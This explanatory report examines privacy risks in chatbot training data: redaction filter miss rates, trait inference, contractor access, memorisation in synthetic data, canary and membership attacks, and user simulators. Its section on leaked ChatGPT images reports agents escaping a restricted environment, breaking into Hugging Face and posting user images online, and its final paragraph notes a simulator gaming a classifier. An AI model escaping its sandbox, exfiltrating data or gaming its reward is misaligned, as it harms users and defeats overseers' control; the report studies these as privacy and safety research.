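where *ℓ* is the model's score for a label at a given token, *T* is the score for moving from one label to the next, and *a* and *b* are scores for starting and finishing on a particular label. The program rules out impossible moves and picks the sequence with the highest total. Engineers can adjust some of the scores to make the filter mask more, at the cost of masking harmless text, or mask less.

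If the filter works as intended, the output is "I'm PRIVATE_PERSON, I do payroll at Pellworth Freight, and I've just found out I have epilepsy", followed by the rest of the request. The employer and the epilepsy stay because the released version has no categories for organisations or health. OpenAI designed the filter to keep context that isn't strongly linked to a person. It has also tuned another version internally with different categories, so its own pipeline may treat an employer's name differently.

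### How much the filter misses

The filter's main result is an F1 score of 96% on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic multilingual benchmark. F1 combines precision, the share of masked tokens that were private (94.0%), with recall, the share of private tokens that the filter masked (98.0%). Recall matters more for privacy, because a missed name may expose someone, while a harmless word masked by mistake makes the data only slightly worse.

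A recall of 98.0% means that the filter misses 20,000 of every million private tokens. After OpenAI corrected errors in the benchmark's labels, the figure fell only to 19,000. But a token may be just part of a name, and readers care about whole names and numbers. The model card's results by language appear to count whole items, because their average F1 matches the score that OpenAI reports for whole items. If so, the filter does not exactly match 35,000 of every million private items in English and 63,000 in Dutch. Some of these items are partly masked, as when the filter hides "Dorota" but leaves "Wilk".

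The other tests were harder:

| Test | Recall | Missed per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PII-Masking-300k, tokens | 98.0% | 20,000 |
| PII-Masking-300k, English, apparently whole items | 96.5% | 35,000 |
| Medical and legal questions, tokens | 79.5% | 205,000 |
| The same, after further training on a tenth of that dataset's training data | 96.0% | 40,000 |
| Short examples with a clue before the item | 86.3% | 137,000 |
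| Short examples with no clue | 58.4% | 416,000 |

The medical and legal questions are closest to Wilk's situation. OpenAI attributes the low recall on them partly to unusual kinds of account number in the dataset, and further training removed most of the problem. A developer can do the same for its own logs, but if the training examples are real conversations, someone first has to read them and mark the private parts.

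A clue is a phrase such as "my home landline number" before the personal detail, and recall falls much more for some categories than for others when it is missing. Recall for names fell from 99.4% with a clue to 88.5% without one, while recall for phone numbers fell from 91.9% to 31.8%. Recall for postal addresses was low even with a clue, at 41.4%, and fell to 21.4% without one. A bare string of digits might be anything, so the filter's misses are understandable, but users do paste in contact lists and table columns without explaining them.

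Unusual formatting also causes trouble. The filter caught 67% of items when the writer spelled out the digits as words and 63% when the spacing was odd. It also loses track when a user introduces a codeword for an account number and gives the number much later. In one comparison across languages, recall was 95.6% for English but below 72% for Turkish, Indonesian and Arabic. (The card elsewhere gives English 86.3%, apparently on the same 1,181 examples, so these scores are better for comparing languages than for judging any one of them.)

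OpenAI warns that the filter may miss uncommon names, names that follow regional conventions, and initials, and that it is more likely to miss names underrepresented in its training data. The filter therefore protects some people better than others. The card's example, "Ben Morgan", is very easy for a filter trained largely on English to catch, but "Dorota Wilk" may be harder.

All these tests of personal details use invented text, and the filter was trained partly on synthetic data. The card contains no test on real chatbot conversations, which are messier than a benchmark, so the true miss rate on ChatGPT's logs could be well above 2%. OpenAI advises developers not to treat the filter as a guarantee of anonymity, and it recommends keeping human reviewers in sensitive fields such as medicine, law and human resources. That is sensible for a hospital that already employs people to handle its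 records, but at a chatbot company it means that more people read users' conversations.

### What a model can infer after redaction

A model can also infer things that a user never states. Zaman and Garimella tested this on 1,057 of their donors, each of whom had more than ten messages and had given their age, gender and country in a survey. They had Llama 3.3 remove every message in which users described themselves, such as "As a 25 year old woman" or "I am Christian". The same model then guessed each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages, with a short explanation.

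They compared the guesses with two baselines. One always picks the most common answer. The other is XGBoost, a conventional classifier trained on word frequencies, writing style and topics in the donors' own messages. The F1 scores below are averages over the possible answers, weighted by the number of donors with each answer. The last row is calculated from the number of donors in each group.

| | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
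| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3, F1 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| XGBoost, F1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Most common answer, F1 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3, share correct | 81% | 76% | 52% |
| Most common answer, share correct | 43% | 66% | 40% |

The result for country is probably the least surprising, though it looks the most alarming. Brazilians were identifiable mostly because they wrote in Portuguese. Zaman and Garimella also give conflicting accounts of whether they removed place names from the text or only counted them. If they left the names in, a message about rents in Lagos would have made Nigeria an easy guess. For gender, the model was right ten percentage points more often than always guessing "male" would have been. For age, it barely beat the conventional classifier, though it was at a disadvantage because it never saw any of the donors' answers.

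The researchers stress how early in a history the model can infer personal details. From only the first 5%, it correctly inferred gender for 73% of users and country for 59%. But donors had sent roughly a thousand messages each on average, so 5% is about 50 messages for an average user. An instruction dataset that takes one request from each person gives a model much less evidence, while one that takes up to 200 per person, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, gives it enough to make such inferences.

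#### Stereotyped errors

The model's mistakes follow a pattern. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, but only 56 of the 697 men for women. It correctly identified the country of 95% of Indians, 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis. Of its 200 wrong answers on country, 113 were the United States or Britain. It didn't correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

The researchers read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions: people who ask about technical subjects are men, people with technical skills live in the West, people who write fluent English are American, and people with up-to-date interests are young. These assumptions would mislead the model about a woman asking about Linux or a 50-year-old learning 3D-modelling software. A model's explanation may not be the real reason for its answer, but the errors here are the kind these assumptions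 would produce.

Wrong guesses protect a person's privacy in a sense, but they do harm if somebody acts on them. Advertisers might show these users the wrong offers. A developer who used this model to check whether women were fairly represented in a redacted dataset would count about 240 women in this group instead of 360.

### Inferring a trait and identifying a person

Zaman and Garimella's experiment supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the usual definition of anonymised text is an illusion. Even if the model correctly infers that a user is an Indian man between 25 and 34, that description fits tens of millions of people. The researchers never tried to identify any of their donors, and a high F1 score for gender doesn't measure how often someone could.

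Wilk's request is the opposite case, because nobody has to infer anything. A colleague could recognise her even with her name masked, but a contractor on another continent probably couldn't without outside knowledge, such as a list of Pellworth Freight's payroll staff. The same redacted sentence can therefore be harmless or damaging depending on who reads it, and a company can't choose the readers once it publishes a dataset.

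Inferred traits matter most when the reader already knows who the user is. A provider that links chats to an account could infer a customer's religion or income without asking. Zaman and Garimella repeated the experiment for 212 Indian donors, adding Google and YouTube histories and more traits. ChatGPT histories were the best source for age (F1 score 0.54), education (0.78) and voting preference (0.52). Google or YouTube searches were better for gender, income and religion. By this measure, chats are about as revealing as search histories, which companies have used to profile people for two decades.

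Traits can also help identify a writer by narrowing down who they could be. Knowing that the writer is a Nigerian woman in her thirties wouldn't reveal her name, but also knowing that she has an unusual job and lives in a small town might. Linking a person's requests together is risky partly because it can combine such details.

A developer could mask jobs, employers and illnesses as well as names, or drop any message that contains such details, as Zaman and Garimella did with self-descriptions. Wilk would be safer, but the chatbot would learn nothing from her about how to ask a manager for different duties because of an illness. Zaman and Garimella instead recommend restricting access to the data, requiring agreements that forbid re-identification and profiling, and repeatedly testing what a model can infer from the filtered text.

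### Contractors who read the conversations

Companies limit who can read logged queries, but many people still have access. In August 2025, Meta's contract workers reported seeing users' names, phone numbers and email addresses, all of which redaction software looks for. Either the company had not redacted those conversations or its tools had failed. Outsiders can't tell which, but the workers saw the users' details either way.

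OpenAI's Project Lily, which Cox revealed in September 2026, is a better test of redaction because OpenAI says it runs Privacy Filter before contractors see anything. Contractors may read entire conversations, and part of their job is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as human. OpenAI acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through, which is consistent with the results in its own model card.

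The summaries of earlier conversations that sometimes appear above a prompt weaken the protection further. Zaman and Garimella's model needed many messages to predict a user's country reliably, but a contractor may learn where the user lives from one line of the summary. A contractor who also reads Wilk's redacted request would know that the user is a payroll clerk with epilepsy, as well as the user's employer and region.

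OpenAI's help page on consumer data says that its "trusted service providers" are bound by confidentiality, and that both they and OpenAI's own staff have access only as needed. These rules reduce the risk, and most contractors presumably have no interest in finding out who wrote a prompt. But Cox, a journalist with no wish to embarrass the users, saw real prompts, so at least one person with access showed them to someone outside the company.

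Cox also asked someone who works with the prompts whether users know that people read their chats. The person replied, "I don't think they would imagine some contractor somewhere" analysing them. This is only one person's impression, but it fits with the prompts in which people asked ChatGPT to keep a secret.

### The leaked ChatGPT images

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its internal training and testing systems had posted images from users' ChatGPT conversations to image-hosting sites. The company found 53 instances, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*. The images came from users who had not opted out of training. Business customers' data was not involved unless an administrator had opted in. Mills describes it as the first publicly known case of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data.

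OpenAI found the leaked images during a review that began after its agents escaped a restricted environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models solving hard tasks with methods their developers did not intend. In *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, Oreskovic (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the image leak was part of the same episode.

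OpenAI had processed the data before the agents got it. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that the company removes account details and then runs a version of Privacy Filter. The released filter works on text, so it can mask the words around a photograph but not a face, house number or prescription label in the photograph itself. OpenAI would not tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them, so the harm could be anywhere from negligible to serious. In *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, three people familiar with the company's practices said that such data may not be fully stripped of personal information and might leak while a model works.

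The agents had access to the images and the internet, and they sent the images out. This didn't require memorisation, whereas the usual worry about training on logged queries is that a model will memorise something and repeat it later. Any company that trains agents on users' data while giving them internet access risks a similar leak. Good redaction would limit the damage but not prevent the leak.

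The count of 53 is small next to ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. The links were also unlisted, so a stranger would need the exact address to open one, and OpenAI says the leaks happened before it added new safeguards. It called the agents' conduct "not an appropriate use of this data" and has had most of the images taken down. In late September it was still trying to remove the rest and expected its wider review to take months, so the count may not be final.

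OpenAI also says that it cannot link the images to users' accounts. De-identification should work this way, and it protects users from curious people inside the company. It presumably also means that OpenAI can't tell the owners of the 53 images that their pictures were online.

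## Whether synthetic text repeats real people's information

A developer who trains only on synthetic queries has no users' messages to redact. But the queries still contain names, employers and illnesses, because a chatbot has to learn to handle messages that include them. Some of those details may belong to real people.

### One query, four possible origins

Suppose a generator writes this query: "I'm Marta Lind, a stock clerk at Harrow Lane Foods. I have epilepsy and need to stop driving between warehouses. Write to my manager and put my number, 555-0142, at the end." It could have come about in four ways:

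- The generator made Lind up, and nobody fits the description.
- The generator made her up, but a real Marta Lind happens to exist. She is a dentist and has never had epilepsy.
- A real Marta Lind told a local newspaper that she had given up driving because of epilepsy, and the generator learned about her from the newspaper's website.
- A real Marta Lind typed this request into a chatbot, the text became training data for the generator, and the generator memorised it.

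Private data leaks only if the generator memorised Lind's own request. Repeating the newspaper story is less serious but not harmless. Lind agreed to talk to a newspaper but did not agree to appear in a dataset, and even public facts about her are personal data under the GDPR.

The query reads the same in all four cases. A web search would find the dentist and the newspaper story. If it finds nothing, Lind may be invented, which is the most innocent case, or she may be a private person whose request the generator memorised, which is the worst.

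Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Privasis*, ran such searches on a synthetic dataset of 1.4 million records full of personal details, including medical, legal and financial documents. They took first names from a US government list and had models invent the rest, without showing them any real documents. An AI research tool then searched for 100 of the invented people. It suggested possible matches for 15. Eight of these shared a real person's exact name and seven had a similar name, but the other details didn't fit. The tool reported exact matches for three more, but the researchers found that the ages and contact details were wrong. Five searches went off topic, and the tool classified the remaining profiles as fabricated. In a larger check, GPT-5 searched the web for 1,000 profiles and classified none as real.

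Evidently, shared names are common and real matches are rare. But finding no matches in 1,000 profiles is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 people in a million profiles. A web search also can't find someone whose details appeared only in a private message.

### Text from the web

A synthetic query can repeat real text from the generator's pretraining data, from the instruction data used to train it as a chatbot, from seeds in the prompt, or from private records that a developer used to fine-tune it. Pretraining data is the largest source, and most of it comes from the web.

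Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, measured how often models repeat web text when nobody is trying to make them. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 ordinary prompts, such as requests for tutorials, film reviews and fictional letters. They then searched 10 terabytes of web text for the output and counted every character in a matching string of at least 50 characters, or roughly nine words. On average, 7% to 15% of a model's output matched. The rates were similar for the chatbots' answers in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

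People repeat much less web text than models do. On the three tasks where the researchers could compare the two, the typical human text had no overlap with web text. Some film reviewers did copy heavily. Of 135 human reviews that were at least 80% web text, 101 repeated older reviews from the same site. The models' overlap was almost twice as high for news events they could have read about in training as for later ones, so memorisation explains part of it.

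Much of the overlap is harmless, though. For example, the phrase "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse" is long enough to count as overlap, but anyone might write it. Explanatory writing overlapped three to ten times as much as creative writing, and six of the nine longest copied strings contained code. A synthetic request for a letter is short and closer to fiction than to an encyclopedia article, so the average overlap probably overstates how much of such a request comes from the web.

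The rare long copies matter more for privacy because a string of 100 characters can hold a name, an address and a phone number. About 2.5% of outputs contained a matching string of that length. At that rate, 25,000 of every million outputs would contain one, though the researchers did not count how many of the strings included personal information. The web text they searched also ended in March 2022 and left out private sources, so they could have missed copies of newer or unpublished text.

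### Text from the generator's own instruction data

A model that generates synthetic queries may have learned to write them from real users' queries. Xu and colleagues built Magpie by having a chatbot write the user's side of a conversation, and left open whether the chatbot was repeating its training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) answered that question for two models whose training data is public.

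They generated a million texts in much the same way as Magpie, using OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, and compared them with the 939,000 examples from its supervised fine-tuning. A common way to compare two texts, *A* and *B*, is to count the single-character changes that turn one into the other:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{changes}(A,B)}{\max(|A|,|B|)}$$

By one convention, a score above 0.9 means the model memorised the text. OLMo 2 rarely scored that high, so by this measure it repeated almost nothing.

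Barbero and colleagues then compared embeddings, which reflect meaning more than spelling, and set a strict threshold of 0.95 after reading examples. In one case, OLMo 2 had written a multiple-choice maths problem with the same calculation, correct answer and working as a training example, but different wrong options. The character score was 0.70 and the embedding score 0.99. Character matching would have missed the copy, which a person reading both problems would recognise at once. The researchers estimate that string matching undercounts this kind of memorisation by at least a factor of ten.

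The undercount matters for privacy because a generator could reword Dorota Wilk's whole request and still describe a payroll clerk at a haulage firm who has just learned that she has epilepsy. Her colleagues would recognise her, even though the character score might be low. An embedding score can make the opposite error. A request that follows hers closely but changes the name, job and illness might score high and reveal nothing about her. A privacy check therefore has to look for the details that identify a person.

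The second model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, repeated some training questions word for word. Its developers had used them only in the last step of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and does not directly train the model to reproduce the questions. Even so, the model was about a million times more likely to generate some of the questions after this step. So a company that uses logged queries only in this step, without human-written answers, can't assume its model won't repeat them.

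Barbero and colleagues mainly asked whether competitors could copy valuable training data, and the examples they discuss at length are maths problems, not personal requests. They studied only open models, and their method does not directly apply to a chatbot behind a company's website. But their results raise more doubt about where Magpie's queries came from. If Meta trained Llama 3 Instruct on logged queries, some of Magpie's four million may be close copies of those logged queries.

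#### From teacher to student

If a generator repeats memorised text, a chatbot that trains on its output may memorise that text too. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, tested this by training a large "teacher" model on a million web texts, then using it to train smaller "students". One student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Another trained on text that the teacher had written, as a chatbot does when it trains on synthetic data. For comparison, the researchers trained a model of the same size directly on the web texts.

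A text counted as memorised if a model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. The last column counts texts that the teacher had memorised but the directly trained small model had not.

| Model | Texts memorised | Memorised only through the teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, 12 billion parameters | 0.33% | – |
| Small model trained on the web texts | 0.17% | – |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 0.07% | 18 |
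| Student trained on the teacher's text | 0.07% | 50 |

Both students memorised less than half as much as the model trained directly on the real texts. The teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that the directly trained model had not. Both students memorised very few of these, but the student trained on written text memorised 2.7 times as many as the other student.

The setup probably made copying easier than synthetic queries would have, because the teacher began each text with 50 real tokens. But the researchers counted only exact copies in this comparison, which could miss near-copies like the one OLMo 2 produced. Borkar and colleagues also cite an earlier study of machine translation in which students usually inherited what their teachers had memorised. Distillation therefore reduces the risk of copying but doesn't remove it.

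### Text from seeds and private records

A generator can copy from a seed without having memorised anything, because the seed is in its prompt. Private details can survive even if the model rewords the seed, as Zeng and colleagues' test of paraphrased records showed. The developer has the seeds and can compare the output with them, but a search for shared strings could easily miss a reworded diagnosis, even though it would catch a copied phone number.

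Fine-tuning a generator on private records is riskier, because the generator can then reproduce a record that isn't in its prompt. In an appendix to their work on private synthetic queries, Yu and colleagues tested this with six canaries, which were plausible requests, such as making the end of an email friendlier, that each contained a made-up phone number or address. They planted two of the canaries once, two ten times and two a hundred times. They checked how the planted number or address ranked among 10,000 alternatives and whether the generator would write it out.

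Generators trained without differential privacy could memorise and leak canaries, while those trained with it did not. The test used only six canaries, but repeating them made it demanding. An ε of 5.94 for one record becomes 594 for a hundred copies, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. Private training therefore protected the repeated canaries beyond its formal guarantee.

#### Detecting a record from synthetic text alone

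Yu and colleagues queried the generator itself, but a company might keep its generator secret and publish only the synthetic text. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) asked what an outsider could learn from the text alone. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, without differential privacy on film reviews or news articles. They put about half of 1,000 canaries into the training data, 12 times each, and had the model generate a synthetic dataset as large as the original.

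Their most successful attack counts pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text. It estimates the probability that word *w*ⱼ follows the word before it as

$$P(w_j \mid w_{j-1}) = \frac{C(w_{j-1}, w_j) + 1}{C(w_{j-1}) + V}$$

where *C* is the number of times a word or pair occurs and *V* is the number of different words. Multiplying these probabilities along the canary gives a score, α. Some canaries score highly just because their wording is common, so the attacker divides by the average score from four other synthetic datasets:

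$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\alpha_i}$$

Only two of those four datasets came from generators that had trained on the canary. A high β suggests that the canary was in the private data.

The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a canary from the training data scores higher than one that was left out. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

| Canaries | Attacker can query the generator | Attacker has only the synthetic text |
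| --- | --- | --- |
| Real film reviews | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Real news articles | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Strange text among film reviews | 0.999 | 0.62 |
| Strange text among news articles | 0.996 | 0.65 |

Synthetic text reveals some information about the records its generator was trained on, but far less than the generator itself does. A canary, a record planted in the training data to test for leakage, had to occur 8 to 16 times as often to be as easy to detect from the text alone as from the generator. A company that publishes a synthetic dataset therefore has a good reason to keep the generator private.

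The strange canaries were easier to detect from the model, but as Meeus and colleagues made them stranger, detection from the synthetic text fell towards chance. Auditors usually plant strange text, such as random digits, because a model can't predict it from general knowledge and has to memorise it. But a model generating film reviews is unlikely to produce random digits, even if it has memorised them. An auditor who used only such canaries could declare a synthetic dataset safe while ordinary-looking records were still affecting it.

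Canaries with an ordinary beginning and a strange ending worked better. When repeated 16 times, they raised the AUC on film reviews to 0.76, compared with 0.67 for canaries that were unusual throughout and 0.74 for ordinary reviews. The researchers think the generator starts with the familiar words and is then more likely to continue into the memorised part. Many real requests have a similar structure. Wilk's, for example, starts like thousands of others about work and then turns to epilepsy and driving between depots.

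The attack does not let a stranger read a private record, though it could confirm that a letter the attacker already had was among an epilepsy charity's records. The attacker needs the full text of the record in advance, as well as the rest of the private dataset to build the comparison datasets. A 50-word canary shared an average of 4.9 four-word phrases with the synthetic text if it had been in the training data, and 4.1 if it had not. Eight-word phrases almost never matched. With false alarms limited to 1%, the attack detected only 5% to 7% of the canaries with an ordinary beginning and a strange ending.

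### Real names in a published dataset

A dataset from GretelAI, a synthetic-data company, shows how hard it is to trace a real detail to its source. The company fine-tuned a generator on 14,306 financial filings by US companies with differential privacy (ε = 8). In *Breaching Privacy in Real-World Synthetic Data*, Priyanshu and Maurya examined 1,034 of the generated texts overnight. They found more than 100 possible names and more than 20 phone numbers, and in several cases confirmed that a name, phone number and email address belonged to the same real person. One text left out a company's name but included its web address and enough of the original wording for them to find the company's filing.

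The filings were public, so the dataset repeated public facts about real people and did not expose secrets. According to Maurya and Priyanshu's later slides on *When Privacy Guarantees Meet Pre-Trained LLMs* (2025), the guarantee covered one document at a time. The generator could therefore have learned a contact's details from several filings by the same company without breaking the guarantee. The filings could also have been in the pretraining data of the generator, a version of Phi-3-mini. The paper's abstract raises this question and leaves it open. If the source documents had been private customer emails, the same kind of output could have been a serious leak.

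### What fine-tuning on generated data revealed

In *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, Akkus, Aghdam and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that generated training data worsens privacy risks instead of reducing them. They report that fine-tuning on generated text raised the number of successful extractions of personal information by over 20% and a membership inference score by over 40%. The researchers were attacking the model's pretraining data, so these figures are not evidence that the generated text contained a lot of private data.

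#### The email experiment

The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models trained on emails from the energy company Enron. They had the largest version continue the openings of 2,220 real Enron emails, then fine-tuned three smaller versions on the results. Each model was given five real pairs of names and email addresses, followed by another name, and asked for that person's address. The researchers counted an answer as a success if it was at least 80% similar to the true address.

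| Pythia model | Successes before | Successes after | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410 million parameters | 36 | 52 | 44% |
| 1.4 billion | 41 | 53 | 29% |
| 2.8 billion | 48 | 58 | 21% |

Even the largest increase was from 3.6% to 5.2% of the 1,000 emails tested. The researchers also searched for the learning rate that made the attack most successful, which is a reasonable way to study the worst case but doesn't show a typical result.

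The generated data also contained real text. The seeds were the first 2,220 emails in the dataset and the test emails were the first 1,000, so the two sets appear to overlap. The researchers' diagram indicates that the fine-tuning data included both the openings and the generated continuations. A model may therefore have been trained on parts of the test emails again just before the test.

The model may also have become better at guessing email addresses. The generated emails contained more than 60,000 pairs of names and addresses, from which a model could learn that Don Hansen's address probably starts with "dhansen". Akkus and colleagues think such patterns help the model recall the real pairs. But results also held steady or improved when they replaced the Enron names and addresses with fake ones, and when they used OPT, a model that had not trained on Enron's emails. The researchers treat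 these tests as confirmation of their explanation.

The tests seem to measure guessing at least as much as memorisation, because OPT was not trained on the Enron emails. A correct guess still reveals someone's address, but it isn't evidence that the model memorised it.

The figures compare each model before and after fine-tuning. They show that generated data can increase a model's risk, but without a copy fine-tuned on real emails for comparison, they don't show whether generated data is as risky as real data.

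#### The legal experiment

For the membership test, the researchers wrote 64 legal tasks with 75 worked examples, taking the inputs from a collection of US court opinions. Llama 3 generated further tasks following the Self-Instruct method, and the researchers fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on them. They then used four attacks to try to distinguish 100 court opinions that were in Pythia's pretraining data from 100 that were not.

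| What the attack examines | AUC before | Best AUC after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the whole text | 0.505 | 0.849 |
| Probability compared with another model's | 0.482 | 0.734 |
| The least probable tokens | 0.468 | 0.871 |
| Probability compared with how well the text compresses | 0.531 | 0.758 |

Before fine-tuning, the attacks did no better than guessing. The scores after fine-tuning are the highest from a search over learning rates, dataset sizes and generator settings, but they rose in every setting. With 200 opinions, chance is very unlikely to explain such large increases.

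The comparison has another weakness. The researchers gave the original model the plain opinions and the fine-tuned model the same opinions inside an instruction template. They argue, correctly, that an attacker may choose whichever format works best, but part of the increase could still come from the format.

The opinions at risk were again from the pretraining data. If the result holds up, fine-tuning on synthetic queries alone doesn't make a model safe when it has already memorised personal data, and may make that data easier to detect. The experiment provides no evidence that the synthetic queries contained anyone's private information.

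### The reply from users of synthetic queries

Developers who use synthetic queries can reply that logs of real queries reveal much more private information. Yu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to search 12,472 real requests from Chatbot Arena, and it flagged more than 6,000 pieces of text as sensitive. People who checked samples agreed with 21% to 41% of the flags, depending on the category, so the requests contained well over a thousand sensitive details. Kim and colleagues found no real person among 1,000 synthetic profiles. The two checks looked for different things, but the gap between their results is too large to dismiss.

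It is also easier to remove personal details from synthetic queries. Masking Wilk's epilepsy would spoil her request, but a developer can change Marta Lind's name, employer and illness in the synthetic query and generate a new answer to match. This protects Marta Lind if she is a real person, and the developer doesn't need to find out whether she is.

Filters can catch some of the memorised text that remains. When Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 texts that their student model had memorised and retrained it, it memorised only four others. They could also predict, before training a student, which texts it would memorise. Aerni and colleagues found that a prompt discouraging copying reduced Llama 3.1's overlap with web text from about 16% to 6%, although models still sometimes copied 600 or 700 characters in a row.

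Filter quality matters a great deal. A general-purpose detector flagged more than 100 times as many items in GretelAI's dataset as the company's own detector did. The general-purpose detector raised some false alarms, but the company's missed more real items. Kim and colleagues tested whether models could remove or blur chosen details while keeping the rest of a record. GPT-5 fully succeeded on 70% of ordinary records and 13% of difficult ones. A much smaller model they trained on synthetic records did about as well, at 72.5% and 12.4%. It is small enough to clean text on a user's own device, so synthetic data can also help protect real conversations.

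A filter that looks for copied text needs something to compare the text with. Some companies appear to check their models' output already. Aerni and colleagues report that Gemini sometimes returned a recitation error and that OpenAI's models occasionally stopped mid-sentence. A developer using such a model has to trust those checks, because only the company can compare a query with its private training data. If the training data is public, as OLMo 2's is, the developer can search it for Marta Lind before publishing the query.

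## How synthetic queries differ from real ones, and whom they misrepresent

A synthetic query that contains nothing about a real person can still be unlike anything a user would type. A generator writing Dorota Wilk's request would probably put the job, the illness and the purpose of the letter in one tidy message. A real user might type "letter to boss cant drive anymore", dislike the result, and only then mention the epilepsy. A chatbot trained only on tidy messages may handle an exchange like this badly.

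### Length, vagueness and typing errors

The clearest measurements of query length come from search tools. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 queries that Danish users typed into a working document-search system with three synthetic sets of the same size. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) compares a month of queries from a shopping site with 118,098 queries that a model wrote for invented shoppers. It also includes 1,214 queries that people wrote for the study, mostly from cards describing a persona.

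| Who wrote the queries | Mean length | Very short queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danish users | 7.0 words | 27.3% (three words or fewer) |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 words | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, writing keywords | 6.5 words | 11.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, writing natural questions | 14.4 words | 0.6% |
| Shoppers | 4.8 words | 47.3% (two words or fewer) |
| A model with personas | 17.6 words | 0.9% |
| People writing for the study | 14.3 words | 0.4% |

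Only 21% of the Danish users' queries were well-formed sentences. Generating keyword-style queries brought the average length close to that of real queries, but very short queries were still less than half as common as among real ones. People who wrote shopping queries on request did little better than the model, so hiring writers wouldn't solve the problem.

People write more to a chatbot than to a search box, so real and synthetic queries may differ less in length there, but the real ones are probably still vaguer. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found synthetic questions more specific and technical than human ones on three of four datasets. A generator that starts from a document can produce questions about exactly what the document contains, which a user usually doesn't know.

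Some developers remove vague requests on purpose. *From Real to Synthetic* bases its SynthQuestions dataset on 29,000 real requests, the most demanding 4% of about 690,000. The selection criteria include specificity, complexity and technical accuracy, so a hurried message about a letter to the boss would probably have been excluded.

Adding typing errors does not make a synthetic query convincing. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o to play a user, make occasional typos and avoid wordiness. A detector of AI-written text still gave GPT-4o's opening messages an average 3% chance of being human, compared with 90% for real ones. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), rewriting benchmark questions in the style of invented users lowered models' scores more than adding errors by fixed rules did.

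These studies reveal little about people who mix languages, because SynthQuestions and the study by Naous and colleagues used only English conversations. It is also hard to compare how often sensitive subjects appear in real and synthetic queries. Mireshghallah and colleagues found them in almost 15% of WildChat queries, but the synthetic datasets were checked for harmful content instead. A safety model flagged less than 1% of Magpie, according to Xu and colleagues, and 4.3% of SynthQuestions. Most of the flagged SynthQuestions queries were in a category called "Specialized Advice", which covers subjects such as medicine and law. A developer who deleted that whole category to make the dataset safer could remove requests like Wilk's.

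### How users behave over several messages

SynthQuestions and Alpaca contain one exchange per conversation, while WildChat averages 2.5 and ShareGPT 3.4. A model can also write the later messages, but models trained as assistants tend to be too orderly when they play users.

Naous and colleagues, working with Microsoft, tried to correct this by training a model, UserLM-8b, on the user's half of the conversation. They took 384,336 WildChat conversations, used 343,951 of them for training, and had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each. UserLM-8b learned to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to end the conversation where the user had. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) presents its successor, UserLM-2.0. The first two rows below are from the earlier study and the rest are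 from the later one.

| Measure | Real users | Assistant playing a user | Model trained on WildChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variety of wording in opening messages, out of 100 | 94.0 | 74.4 (GPT-4o) | 94.6 |
| Detector's estimate that the text is human | 90% | 3% (GPT-4o) | 80% |
| Words used for each part of the task | 34 | 83 (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 59 |
| Parts of the task that the user repeats | 39% | 52% (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 39% |
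| Share of the task stated in the first message | 56% | 70–77% (two models) | – |

Assistant models playing the user also slip back into the assistant's role. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question and the chatbot replied that it didn't know. GPT-4o, playing the user, then tried to answer its own question about 60% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b. Xu and colleagues noticed a similar problem when they extended Magpie to several turns.

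Better prompts help somewhat. *PersonaForge* (2026) gives simulated users detailed personalities and memories, which lead them to reveal their needs gradually. Without the memories, they tended to state everything at once.

Chatbots score lower when simulated users are more realistic. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on 65 maths and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when the simulator UserLM-8b did. Part of that drop may have occurred because UserLM-8b left out more of the necessary information than GPT-4o did and often added its own demands. Gul and colleagues addressed this weakness by rewarding a simulator for conveying the whole task and for producing messages that a classifier mistook for those of a real user. They had to retrain the classifier every 25 steps because the simulator otherwise found a narrow style that the classifier always misidentified as real.

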